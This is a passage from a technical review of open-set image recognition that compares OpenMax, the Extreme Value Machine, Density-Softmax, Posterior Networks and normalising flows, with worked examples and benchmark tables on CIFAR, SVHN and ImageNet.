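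The other difference is the rank weight. The paper prints it as (α − i) ÷ α, which gives weights of 0.5 and 0 when α = 2. Hassen and Chan's *OpenNet* (2020), an implementation that calls the Weibull library in Bendale and Boult's released code, uses (α + 1 − i) ÷ α, which gives 1 and 0.5. *OpenNet* multiplies these weights by the cumulative probability, and the worked example does the same.

The choice of rank weights can decide whether OpenMax rejects an image. With the printed rank weights and the correct cumulative probability, the revised logits in the example are 4.4, 4 and 1, and the unknown entry is 3.6. Class A has the highest probability at 46%, compared with 21% for "unknown", so OpenMax rejects the image only if ε is above 0.46. At α = 10, the top class has a weight of 0.9 under one convention and 1 under the other, so the difference is much smaller.

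### What the theorem on open space guarantees

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax bounds open space risk, the share of a class's accepted region that lies far from its training examples. As a vector moves away from the class mean, F approaches 1 and OpenMax shifts more of the class's logit to the unknown entry, until "unknown" has the highest probability. This limits the size of each class's accepted region, which softmax leaves unbounded.

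The bound holds only in activation space, the space of logit vectors. An image that looks nothing like a known class can still produce a vector close to that class's mean, and OpenMax will then accept it. Bendale and Boult acknowledge a related failure with adversarial images, which are real photographs with tiny pixel changes designed to alter the label. OpenMax can often reject a hammerhead image altered to pass as a scuba diver, but not one altered to pass as a great white shark, because the vectors of the two sharks are too similar. Mahdavi and Carvalho note that OpenMax resists adversarial images better than softmax but fails against sophisticated attacks, and that it does not improve the network's features.

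The argument also holds only if the top logits are positive, which the printed proof doesn't state. The second cat picture at the start had logits of −3, −7 and −8. With the Weibull probabilities and rank weights of the worked example, its revised logits are −0.3, −5.25 and −8, and the unknown entry is −4.45, so OpenMax accepts it as a cat with 98% probability. Moving the vector farther out in the same direction makes this worse, because the revised cat logit approaches zero while the unknown entry becomes more negative. Adding a constant to every logit can reverse OpenMax's decision, even though it leaves softmax unchanged.

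### Known images with new labels

OpenMax can also reorder the known classes. In the worked example, softmax ranks them A, B, C and OpenMax ranks them B, C, A. This does no harm there, because OpenMax rejects the image. When the unknown entry is smaller, the reordering can replace a correct label with a wrong one. Bendale and Boult show a police van that softmax labelled correctly with probability 0.65 and OpenMax labelled an ambulance with probability 0.45. They also show a mushroom that softmax identified with probability 0.999 and OpenMax rejected. A separate density threshold could also have rejected the mushroom, but it could not have relabelled the van, because it never changes the classifier's label.

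OpenMax also struggles with unknown classes that resemble known ones. In another of the paper's examples, it misclassified a subway train, an unknown class, as a streetcar. Softmax gave "streetcar" a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax raised it to 0.64.

### The 2016 test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image classifier that labels about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that were in an earlier version of the dataset but later dropped, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for the 1-vs-set machine, a linear open-set classifier on the same logits.

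OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax at its best threshold, about 4.3% of the test set, and 9,847 more than the plain network, or 12.3%. These totals include the fooling images, which made up half of the images the system should have rejected. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax rejected fooling images much more reliably than real images of unknown classes, so the 4.3% gain probably overstates its advantage on unknown classes.

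AlexNet had learned to separate the known classes in this test, and distance from a class mean works much less well when the encoder has not. In *Finding the Unknown*, Schultheiss, Käding and colleagues (2017) took an AlexNet trained to recognise places and used the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean to detect unknown ImageNet classes, without OpenMax's Weibull step. The AUROC was 71.7% with 10 known and 10 unknown classes, but fell to 54.0% with 500 of each, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

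### Attempts to improve OpenMax

Several later methods keep OpenMax's general design and change one part of it. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) adds synthetic examples of unknown classes, made by a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images. The system can then model unknown classes directly. According to Yoshihashi and colleagues, the method works for handwritten characters but not for natural images, which are too hard to generate well enough.

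Yoshihashi and colleagues change the space in which OpenMax measures distance. Training for classification encourages a network to keep only the information that separates the known classes, so the logits may have lost details that would help detect an unknown class. They therefore train the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it. They append the compressed features used for reconstruction to the logits and measure distances between the combined vectors.

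MetaMax drops the class means. For each correctly labelled image, Lyu and colleagues exclude the highest logit and fit the Weibull curve to the several highest remaining logits, so each image contributes several values to the fit instead of a single distance. On the split of CIFAR-10 with six known classes, they report an AUROC of 93.8%, compared with 67.5% for generative OpenMax and 88.3% for the method of Yoshihashi and colleagues. The result hardly changes when the tail grows from 2 values to 30. Their AUROC comparison does not include OpenMax itself, but they report that MetaMax has consistently higher F1 scores than OpenMax on three types of network.

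### A large-scale comparison on ImageNet

The most thorough test of OpenMax came in 2024. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, divided ImageNet classes into known, negative and unknown groups. Negative classes are sample unknowns, available for training and tuning, while the unknown classes appear only in the final test. There were three versions of the test:

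- **Far unknowns.** The known classes are dog breeds, the negatives are other four-legged animals, and the unknowns are things like vehicles, devices and food.
- **Intermediate unknowns.** The known and negative classes are different hunting dogs, and the unknowns are other four-legged animals.
- **Near unknowns.** All three groups come from the same broad categories.

For each version, they trained one ResNet-50 on known classes alone and another with the entropic open-set loss of Dhamija and colleagues, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on negative images. They then compared several scores on the trained networks, the simplest being the highest softmax probability and the highest logit.

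Their version of OpenMax measures cosine distance between embeddings instead of logit vectors, and multiplies the distances by a constant before fitting the Weibull curve. It accepts or rejects images by the highest probability of any known class, which falls when the unknown entry grows. They tuned the tail size, the constant and α on the negative classes. The best tail sizes were between 250 and 1,000, but an ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, so at the upper end the curve describes most of the class rather than just its tail.

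The comparison also included the Extreme Value Machine, a relative of OpenMax based on distances between classes. For each training image, it finds the nearest images from other classes and fits a Weibull curve to their distances. The curve gives the probability that a new image at a given distance belongs with that training image. The score for a class is the highest such probability over all its training images. A class can therefore have an irregular shape, whereas OpenMax represents each class by a single centre. However, the method has to compare every training image with every image from the other classes and store one curve per training image.

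The table gives results on the unknown classes, in per cent. "Correct at 10%" is the share of known images that a system accepts and labels correctly when its threshold is set so that it accepts 10% of unknown images.

| Training | Score | Far: AUROC | Far: correct at 10% | Intermediate: AUROC | Intermediate: correct at 10% | Near: AUROC | Near: correct at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | Softmax | 88.1 | 55.0 | 77.3 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 54.0 |
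| Known only | Highest logit | 96.9 | 65.6 | 85.2 | 50.1 | 83.6 | 51.9 |
| Known only | OpenMax | 92.0 | 61.6 | 75.9 | 41.6 | 81.0 | 54.6 |
| Known only | Extreme Value Machine | 91.6 | 58.9 | 82.0 | 45.2 | 81.5 | 52.4 |
| With negatives | Softmax | 96.6 | 66.7 | 81.8 | 47.6 | 83.4 | 56.8 |
| With negatives | Highest logit | 97.9 | 67.3 | 82.9 | 49.7 | 83.4 | 55.8 |
| With negatives | OpenMax | 95.4 | 67.2 | 82.7 | 50.1 | 81.5 | 57.4 |
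| With negatives | Extreme Value Machine | 91.9 | 60.4 | 79.2 | 42.3 | 82.8 | 54.8 |

OpenMax does best on far unknowns under strict thresholds. When the network was trained only on known classes and the threshold accepted 1% of far unknowns, OpenMax accepted and correctly labelled 55.4% of known images, compared with 50.3% for the highest logit and 31.9% for softmax. With negatives in training, the figures were 58.6%, 49.6% and 40.8%. OpenMax loses this advantage over the highest logit when the threshold accepts 10% of far unknowns, and the highest logit needs no fitting, tuning or sample unknowns.

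On near unknowns, OpenMax gained only 0.6 points over softmax at the 10% threshold, whether or not the network was trained with negatives. On intermediate unknowns, it did worse than softmax when the network was trained only on known classes. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that no method they tested offers a reasonable improvement over a softmax threshold when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. One of those methods, PROSER, fine-tunes the network on artificial unknowns made by blending features of two known classes. With negatives in training, PROSER had the best result on far unknowns at the 10% threshold, 68.7%, but it fell slightly below softmax on near unknowns.

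The Extreme Value Machine was less reliable than OpenMax. After training with negatives, it labelled only 3.1% of known images correctly at the 1% threshold for far unknowns. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that distances between known classes poorly predict where unknown classes will fall, and that settings tuned on the negatives transfer badly to different unknowns.

OpenMax changed closed-set accuracy slightly, as expected from its ability to reorder classes. Across the three tests and three ways of training, the change ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.1. The third way of training, which gave all the negatives one output class of their own, was generally worse than the entropic loss.

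Training on negatives helped most when the images to reject were new pictures of the negative classes. In the near test, it raised the softmax result at the 10% threshold from 43.3% to 65.6% for these images, but only from 54.0% to 56.8% for classes the network had never seen. A test that draws its unknowns from the negative classes used in training would therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit.

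The best OpenMax settings followed no clear pattern across tests or training methods, so Bisgin and colleagues expect every new dataset to need its own tuning. *GHOST* removes these settings. It replaces the Weibull curves with a Gaussian for each class, with a separate variance for each coordinate of the embedding, and uses deviations from these Gaussians to normalise the logits.

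## How can density and class scores be combined without losing accuracy?

OpenMax reduces each logit by a different amount, so it can replace a correct label with a wrong one. At least three other methods combine density with class scores. A gate, the separate step already described, rejects images of low density. Logit scaling multiplies all of an image's logits by a single number, which shrinks as the density falls. The third method treats density as a count of evidence, as if the system had already seen that many labelled examples near the new image's embedding.

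A density gate cannot change the predicted class, and neither can logit scaling unless part of the classifier is retrained with the scaling in place. Evidence counts can change it if the density model, rather than the classifier, picks the class.

### What a gate costs

A gate can still withhold correct labels. Suppose a classifier has a closed-set accuracy of 90% and a gate rejects 5% of known images. The system then accepts and correctly labels between 85% and 90% of known images. The figure is 90% if the classifier mislabelled every rejected image, and 85% if it labelled them all correctly. If rejections and errors are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

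Accuracy on the accepted images alone can rise even when the gate rejects correctly labelled images. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, its accuracy is 90%. If the gate then rejects 30 mistakes and 20 correctly labelled images, accuracy on the rest rises to 92.6% (880 ÷ 950), but the system labels 20 fewer images correctly.

The rejection rate depends on the threshold, which a user can set to the value that 95% of held-out known images exceed. A threshold set the same way on training images would usually reject more than 5% of new images from the known classes, because training images tend to score higher. The encoder has learned to place them near others of their class, and the density model is fitted to maximise their density.

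With 200 held-out images, chance alone can put the true rejection rate between about 2% and 8%, while with 5,000 the range narrows to between 4.4% and 5.6%. The 5% is also an average over classes, so with ten equally common classes, a gate can meet it by rejecting half the images of one class and none of the others. A separate threshold for each class prevents this, but each threshold is then set using a tenth of the held-out images.

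Blur and noise raise the rate of false rejections because they change the features that the encoder extracts, which moves an image's embedding away from those of clean images. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, fitted a flow to the embeddings of clean CIFAR-10 images and applied it to test images corrupted by blur, noise and similar damage at five levels of severity. The density fell as the severity rose, yet an ordinary classifier in the same paper labelled 76.1% of the corrupted images correctly, against 96.0% of the clean ones. A gate with a threshold set on clean images could therefore reject many images that the classifier would label correctly.

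Some researchers count this sensitivity as a success. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) treats corrupted known images as something to detect and measures detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Like AUROC, AUPR is higher when a score separates two groups better, but random guessing gives 50% only when the groups are the same size. On CIFAR-10, the method's AUPR rose from 57.9% for the mildest corruption to 77.7% for the most severe. In open-set recognition, however, a blurred image of a cat should still be classified as a cat, so a method that does well on this test will falsely reject more known images. If a system is likely to receive blurred images, the held-out set should contain some. Including them lowers the threshold, but also lets more unknown images through.

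### Multiplying the logits by density

Density-Softmax, the method of Bui and Liu, scales the logits. Training has three stages.

1. Train the encoder f and the final layer g as an ordinary classifier, but add a penalty, λ(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)², to the loss. The gradient ∇f(x) measures how fast the embedding changes as the image x changes, and the penalty pushes this rate towards 1.
2. Freeze the encoder and fit a normalising flow to the embeddings of the training images. Divide the flow's density by the highest density of any training image to get a factor s(z), which lies between 0 and 1 for the training images.
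3. Refit the final layer for a few epochs, multiplying its logits by s(z) before softmax.

For a new image with embedding z, the output is

probability of class c = exp(s(z) × g_c(z)) ÷ (sum of exp(s(z) × g_k(z)) over all known classes k)

The penalty is meant to make the encoder 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two embeddings are never farther apart than the images they come from. A small amount of noise in an image would then move its embedding only slightly.

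The multiplication cannot change the predicted label, because scaling every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. The table shows the effect on the first cat picture from the start, which has logits of 5, 1 and 0.

| Factor s | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 82.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 43.9% | 29.4% | 26.6% |
| 0.01 | 34.3% | 33.0% | 32.7% |

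The label is "cat" at every density. As s falls, the probabilities approach one third each. There is still no "unknown" output, so a user needs a threshold to reject an input.

The highest probability is an awkward score to threshold because it mixes two reasons for doubt. A picture in a dense region with logits of 1, 0.9 and 0 gets 44% for cat, the same as the picture with s = 0.1. The first is an ambiguous member of a known class, while the second is clearly more cat than dog but lies far from the training images. Bui and Liu point out that the system can output the density separately, which distinguishes the two cases, and a threshold on that output is an ordinary gate.

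Once the encoder is fixed, only the refit in stage 3 can change labels. On CIFAR-10, with the penalty at its strongest setting (λ = 1), the refit raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.0% and lowered the expected calibration error from 1.7 to 1.5 percentage points. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a classifier is 90% confident about a group of images but right about 80% of them, the gap for that group is 10 points.

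Dividing by the highest training density is unreliable when embeddings have many dimensions. If 640-dimensional embeddings followed a standard Gaussian, their log densities would have a standard deviation of about 18. An image one standard deviation below another would then get a factor roughly 60 million times smaller, and most known images would get nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Bui and Liu's settings include a "scale range" for each dataset, which probably compresses the factor, but it is another setting the user has to choose well.

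Yoon and Kim avoid the problem by using the log density, rescaled to a value s that is 0 for the lowest log density in the training set and 1 for the highest. They use one Gaussian per class instead of a flow, and they do not refit the final layer. They prove that the resulting class probabilities equal softmax with a temperature of 1/s. The temperature divides the logits, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The rule about order fails only for images whose density is lower than that of every training image, because Yoon and Kim set s to 0 for these images and all the classes then tie.

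*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies a density-dependent temperature to 3D object detection, with settings fitted on a separate calibration set. Its detector uses a sigmoid to turn each class's logit into a probability independently of the other classes. A logit of 0 gives 50%, so shrinking the logits towards 0 can raise low scores. A logit of −3 gives 4.7%, but dividing it by 3 gives −1, or 26.9%. One of the paper's variants also shifts the logits by an amount that depends on density, which can correct this increase.

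### Does density fall with distance?

Bui and Liu prove that uncertainty grows steadily as an image gets farther from the training data in embedding space, and that the class probabilities become equal at infinite distance. Both results require density to fall with distance.

The proof of steady growth treats the flow's density as a one-dimensional Gaussian, which has a single peak. The result fails when embeddings form a cluster for each class, as a classifier's normally do. Bui and Liu measure distance as the average distance to the training data. If two equally common classes lie on a line, centred at −3 and 3 and each with variance 1, the midpoint between them is closer to the data by this measure (3.0) than either class centre is (3.4), yet its density is 45 times lower. This is a flaw in the theorem and not necessarily in the method, because an embedding halfway between two classes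 should be suspect, and its low density flags it even though its average distance does not.

The result about infinite distance is better supported. It relies on a lemma about Gaussian mixtures and radial flows, a simple type of flow that expands or contracts space around a point. The lemma does not cover the coupling flows used in the experiments, but its conclusion probably still holds, because these particular flows map distant points to distant points and limit how much each layer can stretch space. The density must also shrink faster than the logits grow. If the logits grow from 5, 1 and 0 to 50, 10 and 0 while the scaling factor falls from 1 to 0.1, the probability of cat stays at 97.6%.

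Unknown images lie at finite distances, so the theorem guarantees little for an unknown class at a moderate distance, and nothing for one whose embeddings overlap those of a known class. The Lipschitz penalty does not prevent such overlaps, because it only limits how far apart similar images can be embedded. It may not achieve even this, since Bui and Liu could not verify that their encoder is 1-Lipschitz. Their upper bound on the factor by which it can stretch distances was 2.8 million, down from 4.5 million without the penalty, although the true factor may be far lower.

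They also argue that scaling by density always reduces the calibration error of an overconfident classifier, but they prove only that confidence falls, and it can fall too far. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time with 95% confidence has a calibration error of 5 points. If scaling cuts its confidence to 60%, the error grows to 30 points.

### Density-Softmax against plain training

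The experimental results are better than the theory. The table compares Density-Softmax with plain training, Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) and a deep ensemble. SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch distances and replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their outputs. The encoder is a Wide ResNet-28-10 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Accuracy is in per cent and calibration error in percentage points.

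| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: calibration error | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: calibration error | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.0 | 2.3 | 79.8 | 8.6 | 76.2 | 3.2 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 0.7 | 80.2 | 2.0 | 76.1 | 1.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6 | 1.0 | 82.7 | 2.1 | 77.9 | 1.7 |
| Density-Softmax | 96.0 | 1.0 | 80.8 | 3.8 | 77.5 | 1.9 |

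Density-Softmax loses no accuracy on any of the three datasets and gains about a point on two of them. SNGP is better calibrated on all three, but Density-Softmax is better calibrated on corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the calibration error is 15.3 points with plain training, 7.8 with SNGP and 6.0 with Density-Softmax. On corrupted ImageNet, the figures are 10.3, 4.5 and 4.2.

Multiplying by density never changes which class ranks first, so the gains in accuracy must come from the penalty, the refit or other differences in training. On CIFAR-10, Density-Softmax without the penalty reached 96.1% accuracy on clean images and 77.0% on corrupted ones. With a strong penalty (λ = 1), accuracy fell to 95.0% on clean images but rose to 80.0% on corrupted ones. Bui and Liu's main CIFAR-10 results use λ = 0.0001, which gave 96.0% and 79.2%. The density factor and the refit contribute more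 to calibration than the penalty does. Even without the penalty, the calibration error on corrupted images was 8.6 points, little more than half that of plain training.

Bui and Liu treated the CIFAR-100 classes as known and measured AUPR for detecting SVHN and CIFAR-10 images as unknown. Their comparison included Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which leaves the softmax unchanged and scores images with a Gaussian mixture, as a gate would.

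| Method | AUPR on SVHN | AUPR on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.2 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 89.0 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| SNGP | 92.3 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Density-Softmax | 91.0 | 80.4 | 80.8 |

SNGP does better on the far unknowns, but the three methods that use distance or density are within a point of one another on the near ones. Like AUROC, AUPR does not measure how many known images Density-Softmax would still label correctly at a given threshold.

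Adding the flow increased prediction time by less than 1% compared with plain training, whereas SNGP increased it by 77% on CIFAR-10. Training takes longer because of the three stages and the gradients needed for the penalty.

### Density as a count of evidence

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, start from a simple way of estimating probabilities from counts. Someone who has seen 50 cats, 2 dogs and no horses can add 1 to each count and divide by the total, which gives cat 51 ÷ 55. With no observations at all, every class gets one third. Posterior Network produces such counts for each image by fitting a separate flow to the embeddings of each class:

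count for class c = N_c × p(z | c)

α_c = 1 + count for class c

probability of class c = α_c ÷ (sum of α_k over all known classes k)

N_c is the number of training images in class c. The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. If the α values add up to a large total, there is little uncertainty about the class probabilities, even if they are close to equal. An invented example with 1,000 training images per class illustrates this.

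| Embedding | Counts for cat, dog, horse | Total of α | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the cats | 50, 2, 0 | 55 | 92.7%, 5.5%, 1.8% |
| Where cats and dogs overlap | 25, 25, 0 | 53 | 49.1%, 49.1%, 1.9% |
| Far from every class | 0.05, 0.002, 0 | 3.05 | 34.4%, 32.8%, 32.8% |

The total separates the ambiguous second image from the unfamiliar third. A user can reject images with a low total. Every flow's density has to integrate to one, so raising it near the training images lowers it elsewhere.

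In this design the density models also determine the label, which is the class with the largest count. If a flow gets the shape of a class slightly wrong near its border with another class, the system mislabels images there, even if an ordinary final layer would have separated the classes well.

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, separate the two jobs. An ordinary classifier supplies probabilities χ_c(z), and one flow for all classes supplies the total amount of evidence, n(z), which is its density times a constant. With C classes, the output is

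probability of class c = (1 + n(z) × χ_c(z)) ÷ (C + n(z))

A Natural Posterior Network predicts a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and equal probabilities for every class, and the density sets the weights. The average ranks the classes in the same order as the classifier, so the density cannot change a label once the network is trained. The density can still affect labels during training, because one loss trains the encoder, the classifier and the flow together, on low-dimensional embeddings.

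Natural Posterior Network and Posterior Network were less accurate than plain training in Bui and Liu's comparison. On CIFAR-10 they reached 92.8% and 93.1%, against 96.0% for plain training. On CIFAR-100 they reached 76.9% and 77.3%, against 79.8%. Neither detected unknown classes as well as Density-Softmax, and on SVHN both were slightly worse than plain training. Posterior Network also had a calibration error of 39.1 points on CIFAR-100. The 1 added to each count may partly explain this error. With 100 classes, an image with a count of 100 for its true class and 0 for the others gets a probability of only 101 ÷ 200, or 50.5%, for its true class.

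The loss in accuracy looks much smaller in the original experiments. On CIFAR-10, Charpentier and colleagues report 87.9% accuracy for Natural Posterior Network. Dropout, which averages the predictions of one network with random units switched off, reached 88.2%, and an ensemble reached 90.0%. All these networks are well below the 96% of Bui and Liu's encoder, so the comparison may not show how much accuracy a stronger network would lose from joint training.

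In the same experiments, the evidence total gave an AUPR of 77.8% on SVHN, better than dropout (73.1%) but worse than the ensemble (82.5%). Its advantage over dropout was much larger (94.9% against 49.7%) on SVHN images whose pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, although a simple check of the pixel range would catch those too. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects only differences that matter to the classification task. If the task is to recognise shapes, the embedding may not record colour, and the method can then miss an object in an unusual colour.

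Training the flow after the classifier can protect accuracy. Charpentier and colleagues tried this with Posterior Network on measurements from electric motors, with two classes held out as unknown. Fitting the flows to an already trained network gave an accuracy of 98.4%, compared with 98.0% for joint training, but the AUPR for the unknown classes was only 71.8%, compared with 88.7%. The separately trained version also needed a normalisation layer after the encoder, without which accuracy fell to 15.1%.

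Later work has mostly been critical. Yoon and Kim argue that both networks rely too heavily on density, which is a problem when the encoder's embeddings are poor. Bui and Liu object that the user has to choose a prior (the amount added to each count) and that a bad choice harms the predictions. Posterior Network also scales badly because it needs a flow for every class. In Bui and Liu's tests, it took nearly ten times as long per image on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

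*probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026) tested Posterior Network on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Posterior Network did worse than a single ordinary network when each method could withhold its least certain predictions. It was also among the worst methods at detecting far unknowns from Textures and iNaturalist.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, keep the counts but train the classifier and the density model separately. Their count for class c is

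n × p(z) × p(c | z)

where n is the number of training images, p(z) is a single density for all classes and p(c | z) is the classifier's probability. If every estimate were perfect, this would equal Posterior Network's count, by Bayes' rule. In practice, the classifier now picks the label. On CIFAR-10, with Gaussians as the density model, accuracy was 95.0%, against 81.7% for Posterior Network. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit, given the 93.1% that Bui and Liu obtained for Posterior Network. AUROC was 96.6% on SVHN and 90.0% on CIFAR-100, about the same as for a deep ensemble (96.3% and 90.7%).

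Carlotti and colleagues also removed each part in turn. Without the density, accuracy stayed at 95.0% but AUROC fell to about 50%, because every image then gets the same total count. Without the classifier, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, but AUROC did not change. The total count therefore ranks images just as a gate on the density would. The counts add class probabilities that become nearly equal for unfamiliar images. Including the density made the probabilities for known images slightly worse, raising their Brier score (the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the true label) from 0.083 to 0.098.

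## How do normalising flows compute density, and why do they fail on raw images?

Density-Softmax and Posterior Network both get their densities from normalising flows. A flow can fit much more complicated distributions than a Gaussian can and still give an exact density at every point. But a flow that models raw pixels instead of embeddings often gives images of unknown classes a higher density than images of known ones.

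### Changing variables

A flow is an invertible function f that maps each data point x to a point z with the same number of coordinates. The designer picks a simple density for z, usually a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. Training then adjusts f until the mapped training data look like draws from that Gaussian.

To find the density at x, imagine following a tiny region around x through f. The region keeps its probability, but its volume changes. If f doubles the volume, the same probability fills twice the space around z, so the density at x is twice the density at z. In general,

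p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) × |det J(x)|

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume there. Training maximises the average of log p(x) over the training data. Maximising the first term alone would make f squeeze every training point into the centre of the Gaussian. The second term prevents this by increasing when f stretches volume.

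A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. Computing the determinant of a general 3,072 × 3,072 matrix takes roughly 3,072³, or 29 billion, operations, and training would need one determinant for every image at every step. Most flows therefore consist of many simple layers whose determinants are quick to compute, and the logs of these determinants add up to the log-determinant of the whole flow.

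### The affine coupling layer

The most common such layer splits the coordinates into two parts, a and b. It copies a unchanged and uses it to shift and scale b:

a′ = a

b′ = (b + t(a)) × exp(s(a))

A neural network computes the shift t(a) and the log-scale s(a). This network can be arbitrarily complicated, because inverting the layer does not require inverting the network. Since a′ equals a, one can compute t(a) and s(a) again and recover b = b′ × exp(−s(a)) − t(a).

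The determinant is simple for a similar reason. The copied part a′ does not depend on b, and each coordinate of b′ depends on only one coordinate of b. The Jacobian is therefore triangular, with ones on its diagonal for a and the values exp(s_i(a)) for b. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so

log |det J| = sum over i of s_i(a)

The next layer swaps the two parts, so that b now determines how a changes.

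In a simple example, a single layer has one coordinate in each part and a two-dimensional standard Gaussian as the base. The network outputs a shift of −1 and a log-scale of ln 2 when a = 0.

| Point (a, b) | Mapped point | Log density of base | Log of volume factor | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | −1.838 | 0.693 | −1.145 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 4) | −9.838 | 0.693 | −9.145 |

For a = 0, this layer models b as a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The point (0, 3) is four standard deviations from the mean, so its density is about 3,000 times lower than that of (0, 1). In effect, the layer predicts b from a. The prediction is −t(a), and a larger s(a) narrows the Gaussian around it.

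RealNVP stacks affine coupling layers, splitting the image in a checkerboard pattern or by channel. Glow adds a learned step between coupling layers that mixes the channels. A residual flow uses layers of the form x + g(x), which are invertible if g always changes by less than x does, and estimates the log determinant by random sampling. A continuous flow replaces separate layers with a network that gives every point a velocity at every moment. These velocities gradually carry noise to data, and the density follows from how much the motion expands or contracts space along the way.

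### House numbers score higher than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles and tested it on SVHN images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of coordinates, so lower values mean higher likelihood. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per dimension. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and SVHN images averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 coordinates the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density of an average SVHN image was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of an average CIFAR-10 image.

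Similarly, a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, gave higher likelihood to MNIST digits. The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN does not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits. Averaging five separately trained flows did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. Two other kinds of generative model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, failed in the same way.

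In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured how well flows detect out-of-distribution data. The table gives AUROC in per cent. Its third dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Known | Unknown | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 6.4 |
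| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0 | 99.9 |

A user who does not know what the unknown images will look like cannot tell whether to reject images with high or low density. Rejecting those with high density would turn the AUROC of 6% into 94%, but the same rule would give about 1% for flows trained on SVHN and would do slightly worse than guessing for CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

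Nalisnick and colleagues proposed an explanation based on pixel variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, close to the centre where density is high. For a version of Glow in which the volume factor is the same for every image, their approximation predicts higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the flow's weights are. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as the explanation implies. In an ordinary Glow, the volume factor also affects the result. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the volume term was higher by more than enough to outweigh the difference.

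### A classifier on top of a flow

In *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), the same team built a classifier and a density model from one network, the deep invertible generalized linear model (DIGLM). A Glow maps the image x to z, and a linear classifier reads the class y from z. Training maximises

log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)

The weight λ is needed because the two terms differ greatly in size. Naming one of ten classes takes about 3 bits, whereas the log-density of an SVHN image is in the thousands of bits. The DIGLM rejects an image if its density is below the lowest density of any training image, minus some slack. For a rejected image, it outputs the overall class frequencies instead of a prediction.

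The table shows the results with SVHN as known and CIFAR-10 as unknown. D is the number of coordinates, so weighting the log density by 1/D gives the average log density per coordinate.

| Weight λ | Classification error on SVHN | Bits per dimension, SVHN | Bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 15.20 |
| 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 | 7.06 |
| 1/D | 5.23% | 2.40 | 6.16 |
| 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 | 7.03 |

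Without the density term, density does not distinguish the two datasets. The smallest positive weight separates them clearly and adds 0.6 points of error. The largest adds 3 points and separates them only slightly better. On MNIST, error rises from 0.67% to between 0.73% and 4.01%, depending on the weight.

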